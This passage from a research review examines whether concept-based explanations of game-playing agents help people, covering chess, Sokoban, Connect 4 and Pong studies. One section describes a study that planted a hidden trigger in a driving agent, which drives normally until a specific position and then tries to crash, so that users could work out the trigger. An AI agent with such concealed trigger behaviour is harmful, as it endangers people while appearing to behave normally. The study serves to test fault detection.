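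They also applied BinProp to AlphaGo's move 37. Using KataGo, an open-source Go program, they found three motifs that held after the move was played out but not after KataGo's top three alternatives. These motifs may help a player see what the move achieves, but they are not evidence of why AlphaGo chose it.

### When does a new concept become part of a vocabulary?

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people need new words for machine concepts, even if existing words could describe anything, because long descriptions make communication slow. Without the word "house", we would have to describe one every time, and couldn't form words like "houseboat". They also think that a new name discourages people from assuming that a machine's concept is the same as a familiar human one. But they accept that people can refer to a concept without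 understanding it, so naming one of AlphaZero's vectors would not be enough for people to understand it.

People can learn a concept from examples alone. Children learn "dog" this way, and chess students learn many themes by solving puzzles. But children also get corrected when they call a cat a dog, and AlphaZero's vectors could be used to correct chess players in a similar way. A player could look at two lines, say which has more of the new concept, and then check which one the vector scores higher. If she were reliably right about new positions, it would be reasonable to say she had learned the concept, even if she couldn't define it. Finding AlphaZero's move in a puzzle is weaker evidence, because she might find it for another reason.

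A program has the opposite problem. Its definition is exact, and anyone can run it, but it may be too complicated to apply in one's head. BinProp allows programs of up to 12,000 characters. One of Fable 5's motifs combines two situations that no chess player would want a single word for. It is true if material is level and the player has a well-supported knight or bishop deep in enemy territory, or if the player is in check but can capture the checking piece and come out ahead.

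Fable 5 combined several ideas in 19 of its 20 motifs, while 20 of Opus 5's 30 motifs each cover one idea, such as the opponent having a badly placed knight or bishop. Players already have words for many of these single ideas. Hewitt and colleagues argue that successful words are neither too detailed to reuse nor too vague to be informative. By that standard, a motif made of unrelated alternatives should be split before anyone names it.

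BinProp partly avoids the problem by reporting only the part of a program that made it true. In one example, it can report that White's bishop on d3 attacks g6 and h7, near Black's king, which a user can easily check on the board. But the explanation then uses words she already knew, and she may never learn the motif used to select those facts.

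## Do these explanations help people?

People usually prefer concept-based explanations to plainer ones, and some studies found that people played a game better after receiving them. There is much less evidence that these explanations help people understand the agent. No published study seems to have tested whether they help people predict when a deep reinforcement learning agent will fail in a new situation, or notice when an explanation gives the wrong reason for the agent's actions.

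### What a study can measure

Suppose a Pong agent follows the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The agent moves up, and a user receives one of two explanations. Both are true statements about the screen, but only the one about the opponent's paddle gives the agent's reason. These are the results we might expect:

| Question | "The ball is above the agent's paddle" | "The opponent's paddle is above the agent's paddle" |
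|---|---|---|
| Do people like the explanation? | Yes | Not much, since it sounds odd |
| Do they play Pong better afterwards? | Yes, they learn to watch the ball | Probably not |
| Can they predict the agent's moves in a normal game? | Yes | Yes |
| Can they predict its moves when the opponent's paddle freezes? | No | Yes |

The explanation about the ball would do better in a study that measured only preference or learning, even though it misleads people about the agent in the situation where the agent fails.

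Studies also ask people how complete an explanation seems or how much they trust the agent. Higher trust isn't always a good result, because someone who learns that an agent ignores the ball should trust it less. *ReShap* (2026) describes a study that measures trust and comprehension separately. In one task, participants work out an agent's next action from a readable version of its policy. In another, they rate how much they trust the agents in pairs of video clips. But the comprehension task only tests whether people can follow the readable version, which may differ from the original policy.

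### Preferring a reason and solving Sokoban

Sreedharan and colleagues tested their explanations from concept classifiers on 100 graduate students. Forty of them compared two explanations of why an alternative plan (the foil) was worse than the agent's plan. One explanation gave a missing precondition or a concept that raised the cost. The other was plainer and gave only the action that failed and where it failed, or the cost of each step.

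Of the 20 students who compared explanations of a failure, 19 found the one that gave a precondition more useful. For explanations of costs, 16 of 20 preferred the one that used concepts. If the students had chosen at random, a result at least this favourable to concepts would occur less than 1% of the time. The researchers hadn't assumed that students would prefer concepts, because the plainer explanations were shorter and people often like short explanations.

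The students were less impressed by how complete the explanations were, giving the ones they had chosen an average of 3.47 for failures and 3.21 for costs on a scale from 1 to 5. They didn't rate the ones they had rejected, so we can't tell from these scores whether concepts made an explanation feel more complete.

The other 60 students played the version of Sokoban where pushing a box requires a switch to be on. They had three minutes, with a bonus for the fastest. Whenever a player tried something impossible, the game showed an explanation and restarted. One group read the missing precondition, while the other saw a saliency map that always highlighted an area including the switch.

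| Explanation | Players | Average time | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | 23 | 44 seconds | 36 |
| Saliency map | 25 | 134 seconds | 53 |

Both differences are statistically significant. The saliency group took three times as long but only about 47% more steps, so they probably spent much of the extra time studying the pictures rather than making wrong moves.

The researchers discarded 12 of the 60 responses because those players hadn't confirmed that they looked at the explanation. The rule is sensible, but it removes a fifth of the data, and the remaining groups may differ in more than the explanation they received.

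The comparison also favoured concepts, because one group received a rule of the game in words while the other had to infer it from a picture. A line from an instruction manual would presumably have worked as well as the precondition. The study shows that the explanation contains useful information about Sokoban, but it doesn't test whether the players understood an agent, because they never had to predict what one would do.

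### State2Explanation

In *State2Explanation*, Das, Chernova and Kim (2023) tried to help both people and the agent with the same explanations. They worked with Connect 4, where players drop tokens into columns to get four in a row, and Lunar Lander, where the player fires engines to land a spacecraft. Their explanations are ready-made sentences, such as an instruction to play column 4 because it takes the centre and makes three in a row.

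To match sentences to moves, they trained a network that turns both into lists of numbers. The training minimises

L = (1/N) Σ (‖s − e‖ − y)²

where s is the list for a state and the move that led to it, e is the list for a sentence, and ‖s − e‖ is the distance between them. The target distance y is 0 if the sentence fits the move and 1 if it doesn't. To explain a new move, the system picks the nearest sentence. If a move is 0.1 away from "blocks the opponent from winning" and 0.8 away from "takes the centre", for example, the user reads that it blocks a win.

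The system almost always found the right sentence in Lunar Lander but picked a wrong one 13.9% of the time in Connect 4. In both games, the researchers labelled the training data with exact rules, so a simple program could have chosen the sentences without mistakes. The network would be more useful in a task where nobody can write such rules. It doesn't use the agent's activations, so its sentences describe what is good about a move rather than how the agent chose it.

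#### Helping the agent learn

During training, the agent received an extra reward whenever the retrieved sentence named a useful concept. In Connect 4, it reached a similar win rate with about 200,000 fewer training samples than an agent rewarded only for the result. In Lunar Lander, it learned about as fast as an agent with the game's existing expert-written rewards, which is unsurprising because the Lunar Lander concepts came from those rewards.

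The gain in Connect 4 came from rewarding good moves early. An agent that received the same rewards directly from the rules learned about as quickly, so the gain didn't depend on putting the concepts into sentences.

#### Helping people play

For Connect 4, 75 online participants played three scored games, then played with a trained agent, then played three more scored games. While playing with the agent, one group received no information about its moves, one saw only the recommended move, and one saw the move with its estimated value. The other two groups read concept sentences, either the correct ones or the ones the network had retrieved.

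Participants given retrieved sentences improved significantly more than all three groups without concepts, and about as much as those given correct sentences, so the wrong sentences among those retrieved evidently did no great harm. But with about 15 people per group, the study could easily miss a moderate effect, and the scores don't measure whether anyone noticed the errors.

In a Lunar Lander study with 105 participants, the basic concept sentences didn't help. The game requires many actions in quick succession, and each sentence could repeat the lander's position, speed, tilt and fuel. The sentences helped only after the researchers removed concepts that weren't urgent and combined repeated actions, for example by telling players to alternate the two side engines for the next four steps to reduce tilt. Participants who received these shorter explanations improved significantly more than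 those who received the full sentences. This fits the evidence from image classification that people struggle with long lists of concepts.

The scoring makes these gains less convincing. A participant's score was their average reward per action, based on the rewards used to train the agents. In Connect 4, these include rewards for the concepts that the explanations recommend, such as making three in a row. Someone who followed this advice could score higher without winning more games, so win rates would be a fairer measure.

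### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero's moves

Schut and colleagues tested whether people can learn unnamed concepts from AlphaZero. The four participants were grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700. Each tried to solve puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, then tried new puzzles for the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain in percentage points |
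|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| Second | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| Third | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 |
| Fourth | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 6 |

Across all three stages, the first three players saw 36 puzzles each and the fourth saw 48. But each test was so short that the gains were only five, three, two and one more correct answers.

All four players improved, but the study had no control group. Grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles might have improved as much by getting used to how AlphaZero plays. The researchers also didn't match the difficulty of the puzzles used before and after, and they acknowledge it may have varied. In a test of 12 puzzles, two unusually easy ones could raise a score by 17 percentage points.

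An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so a player could lose a point for choosing a good alternative. The grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles but then chose another. They may therefore have become better at predicting AlphaZero's moves than their scores suggest, even if they did not always agree with them.

Choosing the same move as AlphaZero also doesn't show that a player has understood the idea. One concept involved playing for space while behind in material. Before studying it, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's pawn move in one puzzle but missed the queen move that was part of the plan. Afterwards, in a new puzzle, the grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's move because the opponent seemed able to keep the extra material. If we only counted matching moves, we'd conclude that the grandmaster had understood the concept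 before studying it and then forgotten it.

### Which explanation do chess masters prefer?

Press and Golubev asked 15 titled players to judge explanations built from BinProp's motifs, the short programs that a language model writes to describe chess positions. Each question showed two positions and two explanations of why one was better. The same language model wrote both explanations, one using BinProp and the other from direct prompting. The players chose the better explanation without knowing which method had produced it.

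The players preferred BinProp in 59.9% of 232 choices. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so they may have had no real preference. Two players who answered the same question agreed 63% of the time, not much more than the 50% expected by chance.

The preference for BinProp was higher, at 74.6%, on questions where the players were unanimous, but selecting such questions magnifies even a slight preference. If two players each independently choose BinProp 60% of the time, they will both choose it in 36% of cases and both reject it in 16%. BinProp would then win 69% of the unanimous questions, even though each player's chance of choosing it was 60% on every question. The interval for the unanimous questions, 48.4% to 94.7%, also still includes 50%.

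### Naming a concept may not be enough

A chess player may like an explanation and still not know what to play. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) tested whether advice helped people play. They gave 30 university students puzzles with no advice, advice from a chess book, or advice that the language model o3 had written from Stockfish's analysis. Stockfish then estimated the chance of winning from the final position. The researchers tried up to three opponent replies at each turn and continued with the one the player handled worst, so memorising a single line wasn't enough.

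| Player | No advice | Advice from a book | Advice from o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.437 | 0.531 | 0.513 |
| o3 | 0.387 | 0.588 | 0.619 |

Perfect play would score 0.722. The book's advice closed about a third of the students' gap to that score, and o3's advice closed about a quarter. However, the advice described concrete moves and replies, so the study doesn't show that concepts alone would help people.

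The researchers tested concepts alone only on language models, using 100 other puzzles. A list of relevant concepts, such as "fork", left o3's score almost unchanged (0.622 without the list and 0.611 with it), while Stockfish's analysis raised it to 0.851. A weaker model improved from 0.195 to 0.320 with the list and to 0.602 with the analysis. A player who knows only that a position contains a fork still has to find it and work out what to do if the opponent avoids it.

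People may not respond to explanations the way language models do. The students gained slightly more from the book's advice than from o3's, while o3 gained slightly more from its own, although the difference for the students was small compared with the variation in their scores. Researchers who test explanations only on language models could choose ones that suit people less well.

### Predicting what an agent will do

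Asking people to predict an agent's actions is a better test of whether they understand it, and a few studies have done this. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a decision tree imitates an agent, and a language model turns the conditions behind one decision into an explanation. In a search-and-rescue game, these conditions include whether a room has been explored and whether it contains rubble. Participants predicted the agent's next actions more accurately with these explanations and found them as helpful as a human expert's.

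Yet a correct explanation of one action doesn't guarantee a correct prediction of the next. Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4 explain and predict the behaviour of agents in this game. In one set of 20 cases, the agents prioritised clearing rubble and had a short-term goal. When GPT-4 received the tree's conditions, it identified the goal every time but predicted the next action correctly only 40% of the time. When it received examples of the agent's behaviour instead, it identified the goal 75% of the time and predicted the next action correctly 75% of the time.

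*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* tested whether people could predict how a team of agents would do in a new situation. Participants saw a map where the team had failed to do a task, along with an explanation of which conditions were missing, and then predicted what would happen on a different map. They did better with these explanations than with ones that described each agent separately, probably because the separate descriptions left out how the agents depended on one another.

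### Finding the cause of a failure

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets users ask questions using concepts and get answers as video clips. In a driving game, for example, a user can request clips where the agent starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4.

The researchers planted a fault in the agent. It drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, and then it tried to crash. Thirteen graduate students watched two clips of the fault and guessed the trigger. Eight then investigated with ASQ-IT, while five watched clips that a program had selected as important. Naming the exact trigger scored 3, and a partly correct answer scored 1. A first guess that included the exact trigger among several suggestions scored 2.

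| Tool | Average score, first guess | Average score, final answer | Found the exact trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQ-IT | 1.0 | 1.88 | 4 of 8 |
| Selected clips | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1 of 5 |

The ASQ-IT users improved because they could look for clips that would prove them wrong. Someone who suspected lane 2 could ask for clips of the agent in lane 2 without a car below it. In the other group, three people gave up the correct answer for a vaguer one. ASQ-IT users were also more satisfied, but one became more confident in an answer that was only partly right. The groups are very small and started with quite different scores, so the table is only weak evidence that ASQ-IT works better.

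A larger study explained an agent's failures with pictures rather than concepts. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, showed 70 people an agent failing to make coffee in a simulated kitchen because someone had moved, blocked or removed an object. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots. About half also saw generated images of what the kitchen should have looked like for the agent to act correctly, and this group was significantly better at identifying the cause of the failure.

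This design would suit concept-based explanations well. Participants choose one of four objects and one of four things that could have happened to it, so a random guess has a 1 in 16 chance of being right. The researchers know the true cause because they created the fault. They could easily replace the images with a sentence such as "the agent expected the stove to be on the left".

### Would people notice a wrong explanation?

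*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) says that research on concept bottlenecks in reinforcement learning most urgently needs user studies, because researchers often claim that bottlenecks are interpretable but rarely test this with users.

The best evidence about detecting errors comes from classifiers. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 705 participants in total. In one, people decided whether emails were fraudulent, either alone or with help from a model that classified 80% of the emails correctly. The model used six concepts, including time pressure and a request to reply.

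| Help from the model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| Its answer | 81% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% |
| Its answer and concepts, which people could change | 83% |

Showing people the model's concepts made no significant difference to their overall accuracy. But on emails that the model got wrong, people were right 68% of the time with the concepts and 55% with only the model's answer. The concepts seem to have helped some people recognise wrong answers. For example, if the model missed the time pressure in an email demanding payment today, a reader could see the mistake. From this study and another about identifying sparrows, Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts help only when people find the task hard, can easily recognise the concepts and actively change the concepts' values.

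Participants in these studies could compare each concept with the email or photograph in front of them. This comparison can reveal a concept with the wrong value, but not a true concept that the agent ignores. For example, a user who reads that the Pong agent moved up because the ball was above its paddle can check the ball's position on the screen, but not whether the agent used it. Even false statements about the situation can be hard to catch. Zhang and colleagues found that laypeople struggled to identify facts that the language model had made up.

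To test whether people can detect a wrong reason, researchers could show them normal Pong games played by an agent that follows the opponent's paddle. One group would read the wrong explanation, about the ball, another would read the correct one, about the opponent's paddle, and a third would get no explanation. Everyone would then predict the agent's moves after the opponent's paddle froze and say how confident they were. If the group that read about the ball did worse than the group with no explanation, the wrong explanation would have left people with a poorer understanding of the agent than just watching it play.
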